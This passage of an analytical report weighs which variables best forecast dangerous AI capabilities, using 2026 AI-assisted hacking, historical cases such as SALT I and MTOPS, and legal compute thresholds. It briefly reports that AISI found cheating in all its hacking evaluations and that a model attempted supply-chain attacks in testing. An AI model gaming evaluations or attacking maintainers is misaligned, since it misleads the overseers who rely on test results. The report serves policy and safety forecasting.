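As with errors in the human timings, only a slope *b* other than 1 changes the doubling time. Costa estimated *b* at 1.21, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1.21 would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137 even with no change in the models, which could explain most of the fall to 131 days that METR reported.

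With seven models, a comparison like this can reliably detect a change of scale only if it is about 25% or larger. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change would take about 31 shared models for METR's test, and 23 for MMLU and its successor, MMLU-Pro. Over ten doublings, even a 10% change adds or removes a whole doubling.

Getting 31 shared models is difficult. METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models from the first version of its test, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Costa suggests running a fixed panel of open-weight models on every new version of a test. These models remain available once people have downloaded them and usually have a compute estimate, so the panel would help with both missing models and missing compute estimates. But open-weight models trail the frontier and may fail nearly all of the longest tasks, where the comparison matters most for frontier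 forecasts.

A test can also change while its tasks stay the same. METR switched the software it uses to run its tests and repeated the old tasks on five models. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes are within the margins of error, but a forecaster could easily mistake them for real differences in progress.

Independent measurements would help expose such problems, but there are few. Of the 71 substantive measurements Costa collected, 52 came from METR's horizon programme. An error in METR's tasks could affect all 52, so their agreement is weak evidence that the trend is right.

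### A rule for dropping a variable

Forecasters should decide in advance what would make them give up a variable, because after a miss it is easy to find an excuse for keeping a favourite. Suppose a government uses the task horizon to project when a company could lose control of its AI research. Every six months it compares the horizon with an outcome closer to the danger, such as how much AI has sped up the company's research. It could adopt this rule:

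1. *Before each check, record two forecasts with 80% ranges.* One is for the horizon. The other gives the research speed-up expected at each possible horizon. Record the version of the test, the tools the model gets and its compute budget as well.
2. *Refit the growth rate* if the horizon falls outside its range on the same side at two checks in a row.
3. *Replace the variable* if the speed-up does so, given the horizon that METR actually measured.
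4. *Break the trend line* whenever the test changes, and rejoin it only after about 30 models have taken both versions.
5. *Name the replacement now*, and record its forecasts alongside the first variable's, so that nobody can later pick whichever one gives a convenient date.

If the ranges are well calibrated and the errors are independent, a result falls above its range 10% of the time and below it 10% of the time. Two misses in a row on the same side then happen by chance only 2% of the time, so a rule that discards a variable after two such misses would rarely discard a good one.

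The rule is slow, though, because two checks take a year, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in that time. The government should therefore take extra precautions after the first miss in the dangerous direction, but change its forecasting method only after the second.

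## Hacking by AI in 2026: which variables gave warning

Hacking is a fair test of the five variables. In spring 2026 the best models became much better at it, and in the autumn officials reported a rise in real attacks. For a forecaster in March, the variables that helped predict the models' improvement were of little use for predicting the rise in attacks.

### From April to December

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It gave the model only to a few major technology companies, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,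 compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, completing the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models on that network could easily be luck. Both networks were small and undefended.

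In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in their software, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's Luke Emberson. The same month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK and the US, warned that AI could transform hacking within months.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still saw no such rise on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Even professionals who monitor attacks apparently took about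 two months to recognise the change.

### How far ahead of trend Mythos was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index, using much the same method as for its general index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

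The later version of Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5, though sceptics had argued that the two models were about equally good. Epoch AI found that they had seemed about equal because some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the benchmarks were too nearly saturated to measure the later version's lead.

The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and no unsaturated public benchmark measured it. The surge in disclosures may reflect a jump in that skill too, but some of it may be due to spending, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on using them.

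The maintainers of curl, which is among the most heavily checked software in the world, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that those scanners had missed and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. The June surge therefore partly reflects spending, and a forecaster should not add it to a capability trend as if it were a test score.

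### What the five trends implied in March

Parameter count and training compute gave outsiders no warning, because Anthropic published neither for its leading models. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year implied that compute would grow only about 31% in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time elapsed, but that companies' renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. If so, parameter count may have been close to the cause of the jump. A regulator with access to Anthropic's plans could have known about the larger model months in advance, but not what it would mean for hacking.

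The trend in the general capability index predicted general capability well. Extending its rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 159 for April 2026 and 162 for June, which match the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in those months. But GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of trend in hacking, even though it was exactly on trend overall. Anthropic's own version of the index did jump with Mythos Preview, by about as much as it normally rose in half a year, but that was known only when the model was announced.

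According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. That is a reason to expect the general index to predict the direction of hacking skill, although GPT-5.5 shows that the two can rise at different rates.

Two other series measured task horizons specifically for hacking. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models of February 2026 had a 50% horizon of about three hours. AISI's series, which uses 80% reliability, showed a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026.

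These figures are enough to work out when a forecaster in March should have expected a model to beat AISI's 32-step network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours:

doublings needed = log₂(20 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.7

- At one doubling every 5.7 months: about 16 months after February 2026, or June 2027
- At one doubling every 4.7 months: about 13 months, or March 2027

Mythos Preview completed the network in more than half its attempts in spring 2026, about a year early. The computing budget explains part of that gap. In both series, a model could use only 2 to 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas AISI allowed up to 100 million on the network. AISI uses the low limit to keep results comparable over time and acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. An attacker can pay for more tokens, so a forecaster should project the horizon at the budget an attacker would have.

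The hacking horizon still gave the best warning of the five variables. AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen by about 40% in three months, and a government should take extra precautions when a forecast first underestimates the danger like this. But the February estimate was internal and did not become public until May. The series has since run out of hard tasks, as Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

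Deployment breadth, measured by number of users, could not have given warning of a model that only a few companies were allowed to use.

### Testing the ability itself

A forecaster who doesn't trust general trends can look at direct tests of the dangerous ability, such as AISI's simulated networks, which gave some warning. No model had completed the 32-step network before April, so the count of completions gave no warning. But Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway on average, so a forecaster tracking the number of steps had reason to expect a full success fairly soon.

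AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The earlier networks contained deliberate weaknesses for a model to find, but this one had none. AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

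Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no human or AI defender responded to the attack, and the network was much smaller and tidier than a real company's. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

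Going from no successes to nothing but successes also makes progress look more sudden than it was. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations on real software and hardware, with tasks at four levels of difficulty:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, but the score is still low enough to measure further gains by the next model. The difficulty labels are less useful than they seem, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

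Direct tests also saturate quickly. Epoch AI described ExploitBench as unsaturated in June, but by September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on it, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Even a test's builders can find its results hard to predict. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so someone has to read a test's records before trusting its score.

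Direct tests help forecasters mainly because their results need less interpretation. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models, a conclusion nobody could have drawn from a score of 169 on the general index.

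### Cheap models and the autumn attacks

The attacks that began to rise in September looked quite different from what these tests measure. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), summarised by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers exploited no new weaknesses. AI agents made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and attackers ran them on "cheap, capable open models" or on access bought from illegal resellers. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

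The NCSC had earlier described this kind of attack, forecasting that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not fixed known flaws. For forecasting such attacks, when an adequate model becomes cheap and easy to get matters much more than how good the best model is.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured both price and availability in July. On short hacking tasks, it matched two open-weight models with closed ones of similar skill and compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

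| Open-weight model | Closed model of similar skill | Delay | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro is about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. Under the attack formula used earlier, a criminal with a fixed budget could therefore make up to 45 times as many attempts, each with about the same chance of success on an easy target. AISI also found that the open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. But the open-weight models lagged further on AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind.

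The delay between closed and open-weight models could have given a usable forecast. AISI had found that open-weight models released in 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, so an open-weight model of the same skill could be expected between August and December. GLM-5.2 reached that level on the short tasks in June, and the attacks increased from September. This method predicts the timing better than any of the five variables did, but it depends on choosing Opus 4.6's skill as the dangerous level, and nobody had shown by March that this was the right choice.

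Deployment breadth is the closest of the five variables to price and availability, but user counts would not have shown the change because they leave out private copies of open-weight models. Even if those copies were counted, a few thousand criminals would be too few to notice among a billion users.

### Other explanations

Some of the reported rise could come from better detection. The NCSC says the attackers' tools are easy to spot, and more defenders were presumably looking for them after the June warning. The reported rise is also in AI-assisted attacks, which can increase while the total number of attacks stays the same if criminals switch to AI tools.

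*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that private companies also noticed a rise. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms no longer have capacity for new work and blame AI, though others disagree. Security firms have an interest in describing the threat as serious, but turning away customers loses them revenue, so this is fairly good evidence that the rise is real.

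The rise may also continue an older trend. Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that nationally significant attacks in the UK doubled in the year covered by the NCSC's 2025 review, before any of these models existed. Calls to the agency for help stayed flat that year, so whether there is a rise to explain can depend on what is counted.

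Third, the surge in fixes may itself have revealed flaws that attackers could use, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test. The frontier models would then have contributed indirectly. But the NCSC's examples are forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, which have little to do with newly disclosed flaws.

The rise is probably real, and cheap, available models probably contributed a good deal to it. How much they contributed is unclear, because "a marked rise" gives no figures to which a forecaster could fit a curve.

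The same pattern may not hold for other dangers. A fall in model prices matters unusually much for hacking, whereas someone making a biological virus still has to pay for a lab and learn to work in it. A company could lose control of its own AI research even if no outsider had access to the model, so the frontier matters more for that danger than the price of last year's skills. The experience of 2026 applies best to harms such as online fraud, where many people would attack if it were cheap enough and models well below the frontier already have the skill needed.

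## Earlier forecasts and treaties that followed the wrong quantity

Chip makers, arms negotiators and export officials followed the wrong quantity decades before forecasters of AI hacking did, and so did people forecasting AI itself.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it runs each second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles per second. For decades it was the usual shorthand for how fast a computer was. The 2001 edition of the chip industry's joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), projected clock speeds of 1.7 GHz in 2001, 4.0 GHz in 2004 and 6.7 GHz in 2007, a doubling roughly every three years (reproduced in Kahng, 2002).

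This looked reasonable because transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, were shrinking ahead of schedule. Semiconductor Digest reports that the industry had reached one feature size a year earlier than the 1999 roadmap had projected. Smaller transistors switch faster. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out how to shrink them without making the chip hotter, a rule now called *Dennard scaling*. The heat from switching depends on three quantities:

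power per transistor ∝ C × V² × f

Here *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. Suppose each generation of chips shrinks every dimension to 0.7 times its previous size, as the 2001 roadmap assumed. Under Dennard scaling, *C* and *V* fall by the same factor, and *f* rises 1.4-fold. Power per transistor is then multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, which is about half. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

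The rule stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. To run at a lower voltage, transistors must also switch on at a lower voltage, and each tenth of a volt cut from that threshold lets roughly ten times as much current leak through when they are off. By the mid-2000s the voltage was stuck at about one volt. With *V* constant, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, about the same as before, but in half the area, so every generation would have doubled the heat per square millimetre. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, and its new desktop chips of 2007 ran at about 3 GHz, less than half the roadmap's figure. Transistor counts kept growing, and chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip.

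There had been warnings. Design & Reuse reports that the 1999 roadmap marked unsolved technical problems in red, and that most were still unsolved two years later. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) acknowledges that earlier editions had assumed technology need only advance "straight ahead". But engineers had also raised false alarms. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) recalls that engineers in the mid-1970s predicted chips would soon be too hot to cool, and that the industry then solved every problem they had listed. Moravec dismissed articles that made similar predictions in 1996. The dismissal was right for total computing power, which kept growing, but wrong for clock speed.

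Software developers had to do much of the work of adapting. A program written as a single sequence of steps no longer ran much faster on each new chip, so they had to divide the work among cores. Neural network training is easy to divide, so AI forecasters would have done far better to track total operations per second.

### Missile launchers under SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year agreement on nuclear missiles, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Its text, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), bars both sides from building more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. It also limits submarine missile launchers to those in service or under construction, apart from agreed replacements.

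Launchers were a natural thing to limit because analysts could count silos and submarines in satellite images but couldn't see inside a missile, and for most of the 1960s each launcher had threatened one target. The Soviet Union was also adding launchers, going from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500 during the talks, according to Russian Life (2007). The United States had stayed at 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 submarine-based missiles since 1967.

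The number of targets a country can hit is its number of launchers multiplied by the number of separately aimed warheads on each. The agreement froze only the number of launchers. New *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles* (MIRVs) allowed one missile to send warheads to several targets. A US briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), estimated that MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on the country's Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100.

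The increase at sea was larger. The US Navy fitted 31 submarines with 16 Poseidon missiles each, and each missile typically carried about ten warheads, for a total of about 4,960. The other 160 submarine missiles could each hit one target. Altogether, the same 1,710 launchers could now hit about 7,200 targets, an average of more than four each.

US officials knew this when they signed, since the briefing paper dates from the same month. Leaving MIRVs unrestricted preserved an American lead. *SALT Treaties* explains that the United States had successfully tested them before the talks opened, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and that the negotiations therefore did not restrict them.

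The lead was temporary because the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s, on larger missiles with room for more warheads. According to *SALT Treaties*, the growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of both SALT I and SALT II.

The freeze may still have prevented a larger Soviet buildup. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, so five more years at that pace would have added 1,000 launchers, each able to carry several warheads. According to the briefing paper, though, the Soviet Union may not have intended to build any more.

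Negotiators partly corrected the omission in 1974. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives the limits they agreed at Vladivostok as 2,400 missiles and bombers on each side, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. At ten warheads each, those 1,320 could still have carried 13,200. START I, signed in 1991, also limited warheads and let inspectors check the numbers.

### Computer exports and MTOPS

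In the 1990s, US companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, because the buyers might use them to design weapons. The government measured a computer's power in *MTOPS*, millions of theoretical operations per second. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, notes that MTOPS measures raw performance, not how well a machine runs any particular program.

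An exporter could calculate the figure from a computer's design, and at first few countries could supply a powerful machine. The Commerce Department's rule, according to GAO, was to set the limit above whatever a buyer could get elsewhere. But what buyers could get elsewhere improved quickly, so the government kept raising the limit. For civilian buyers in the group of countries that included China and Russia, it rose as follows:

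| Date | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The last two figures come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The limit grew 27-fold in six years, doubling every 15 months, so it tracked the computer market rather than a fixed level of danger. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001. A study for the government had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit, but the president's report to Congress covered only 22 of them.

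A machine's MTOPS rating no longer indicated what a buyer could do, for two reasons. First, buyers could connect ordinary computers into clusters, some of which already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. A computer with four of the newest processors would be rated at about 24,000 MTOPS and need no licence, but three of them would nominally total 72,000. Second, MTOPS had become an unreliable measure because it depended mostly on clock speed and ignored how fast a computer could fetch data from memory. Two computers that performed equally well could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit.

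The government had heard about both problems. Officials, companies and academics found at a December 1997 meeting that real performance could differ from the MTOPS figure by a factor of two. The Commerce Department's technical advisers reported on clusters in May 1999. In February 2000, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". The limit still rose to 190,000 MTOPS two years later. By 2006, the government had replaced MTOPS with "Weighted TeraFlops", another measure of computing performance, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

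How much harm this did is unclear. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* records that in 1997 several powerful computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence. But the rules then left exporters to work out whether a customer was military, so a better unit might not have stopped those sales. Clusters were also harder to run than to build, as officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO, so a buyer did not get the full equivalent of a licensed machine. GAO found that the government had never assessed which countries could use such computers for which weapons, so the government could not know what a given limit prevented.

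### Forecasting AI from the human brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI by estimating how much computing the brain does and when computers would match it. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how the forecast changed:

| Period | Brain's operations per second | Basis | When computers would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of the Moon landings |
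| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | The retina, scaled up by volume | About 2030, for $1,000 |

The retina was a sensible place to start because programmers had written software for a similar job. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴. The price of computing had also been falling steadily for decades.

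Moravec's hardware forecast was very accurate. Grace (2015) found that prices were consistent with Moravec's trend from the 1990s. In 2022, Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card (under $1,000 in 1998 money) that performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second.

The weakness was in inferring intelligence from hardware. By 2004, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a $6 million cluster that exceeded the 10¹³ operations a second Moravec had once estimated for the brain, but nobody knew how to make it think. The speed at which a brain runs also doesn't indicate how much computing it takes to train one.

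Moravec had tested the brain estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain. Moravec took this as support, reasoning that a champion could plausibly apply that much of the brain's power to chess. A tenth or a hundredth would have been just as plausible, so the test could hardly have failed. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or the most powerful one available. These two assumptions could give very different dates.

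Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used a more careful version of the method. It estimates the compute needed to train a *transformative* AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates start from several quantities, such as the computing a human brain does and all the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. The report then projects when somebody could afford that much compute, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and algorithmic progress. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

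*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra updated mainly because an AI that could automate most AI research now seemed transformative enough, since it could quickly lead to the other capabilities. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

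Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that the biggest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that it made training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but later data suggested about 3 times. With smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, so at a constant growth rate *g* the wait is:

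years = 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

This gives about 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the observed one. By comparison, a tenfold error in the amount of compute required shifts the date by only one or two years. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, gives 2030 with the newer growth figures.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the date depends on how much computing power exists, how fast knowledge of AI improves, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. A forecaster can extrapolate only the first, and not knowing even one of the others is enough to ruin the prediction. Yudkowsky says Moravec got the hardware almost exactly right and still failed to predict AI. This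 is somewhat unfair, because it treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, whereas Moravec's own account gives 2020 or 2030 for an affordable computer.

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was useful as a rough upper limit, which is also the point of his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If brute force would be affordable by a certain date, somebody would probably have succeeded by then, either that way or by a cheaper route. But his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* also quotes Cotra as treating the result as "a rough central estimate". The 2052 date still looks fine as an upper limit but decades too late as a central estimate. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts based on compute now centre on the 2030s.

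Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but his reason was mostly wrong. Karnofsky quotes Yudkowsky's guess that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level expected of GPT-4. Today's frontier models descend from that design and are far better than that. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that models that reason before answering are the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. These models did speed up progress, but the tenfold saving in pre-training that Epoch AI estimated accounts for only one of the twelve orders of magnitude.

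The same essay makes the better point that nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computing in the evolutionary anchor. No experiment connected the anchor's total, or the estimate for the brain, to what a trained model could do. Alexander defends averaging the anchors because the extreme ones roughly cancel out, but adds that this may have been luck. The AI Futures Project now uses METR's task horizon to set the effective compute required, which at least ties the requirement to measured performance.

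Cotra gave the clearest warning in the report itself, noting having spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part. The estimate of that progress relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which had found that the compute required halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to about 2.5 years, expecting slower progress on harder tasks.

The late projected date probably reduced urgency somewhat. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* with some inside knowledge agrees that around 2020 Open Philanthropy expected transformative AI in about 30 years. In 2022, Cotra thought the shorter timeline would change recruiting more than spending, because the funder already wanted to spend more on AI risk but lacked the staff to find and evaluate grants.

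### Which failure threatens which variable

| Failure | Earlier case | Effect on a projection | AI variable most open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical limit | Clock speed | The variable stops growing, so the projection is too high | Deployment breadth, counted in users |
| Substitution by those being regulated | MIRVs, computer clusters | The danger grows while the variable stays still | Training compute |
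| A unit that stops describing the machine | MTOPS | Equal values no longer mean equal capability | Parameter count, benchmark scores |
| An anchor never tied to the outcome | The brain's computing power | The curve may be right, but the danger may begin at another value | Task horizon |

Population limits the number of AI users, much as heat limited processor clock speed. AI use can keep growing after the number of users levels off, as computing performance did after clock speed leveled off.

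A company that wants to stay under a limit on training compute can distil a larger model or use more compute on each answer. As with MIRVs, developers adopted these methods for reasons other than evading a limit, so the methods would weaken one even if nobody tried to evade it. Physical or financial constraints, such as a shortage of electricity, could also stop training compute from growing.

Mixture-of-experts models have already made parameter count an unreliable proxy, as MTOPS became earlier. Benchmark scores can also become unreliable through contamination or a change in the test.

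The weak point in forecasts based on the task horizon is the value at which the forecaster assumes the danger begins. Nobody has shown that a company would lose control of its research when the horizon reaches a month or a year of human work, though either sounds like a natural threshold, much as the brain's computing power did. If horizons grow tenfold a year, setting the threshold ten times too high puts the forecast date a year late. That error would hardly matter in a thirty-year forecast, but it matters more now that some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

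## Laws and company commitments tied to each variable

A *trigger* is the value of a variable at which a legal duty or company commitment begins to apply. These are the main ones:

| Mechanism | Variable and trigger | Duty it starts | What would break the link to danger | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Better algorithms, distillation, more inference compute | The Commission, by delegated act |
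| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU, among other criteria | None by itself, but it supports a decision to impose the same duties | A few users with dangerous access, private copies | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus company revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | Leading models that need less compute, capable models from small companies | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
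| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | The same | The legislature |
| US chip export rules | A chip's processing performance, and since January 2026 its memory speed | Exporter needs a licence | Rented or smuggled chips, better algorithms | The Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's safety policy | AI that could replace the research staff, or that doubles the pace of progress | Tighter security, logs of all AI development, outside review | Saturated benchmarks, an unusually slow baseline | Anthropic |
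| OpenAI's safety framework | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release, or already during development | Tests that miss what a model can do | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | "Critical capability levels" in similar areas | Safeguards and a review before release | The same | Google DeepMind |

### Why the EU chose 10²⁵ FLOP

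The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this threshold. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

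The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act's scope also matters for the danger of losing control of AI research, because the Act may cover models a company never releases, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

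In December 2023, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The Commission explained that this covered the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold was therefore based on which models led the field in 2023, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that level. Two months earlier, a US executive order had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above every model then known. The US figure was higher because it was meant to catch the next models, while the EU wanted to include the best existing ones.

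The EU's training-compute threshold soon stopped distinguishing frontier models from others. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that there will be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

### The dispute over raising it

France and Germany pushed in 2025 for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument.

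The Commission can change the compute threshold by a *delegated act*, without reopening the law, and it preferred to keep this question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of additional models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

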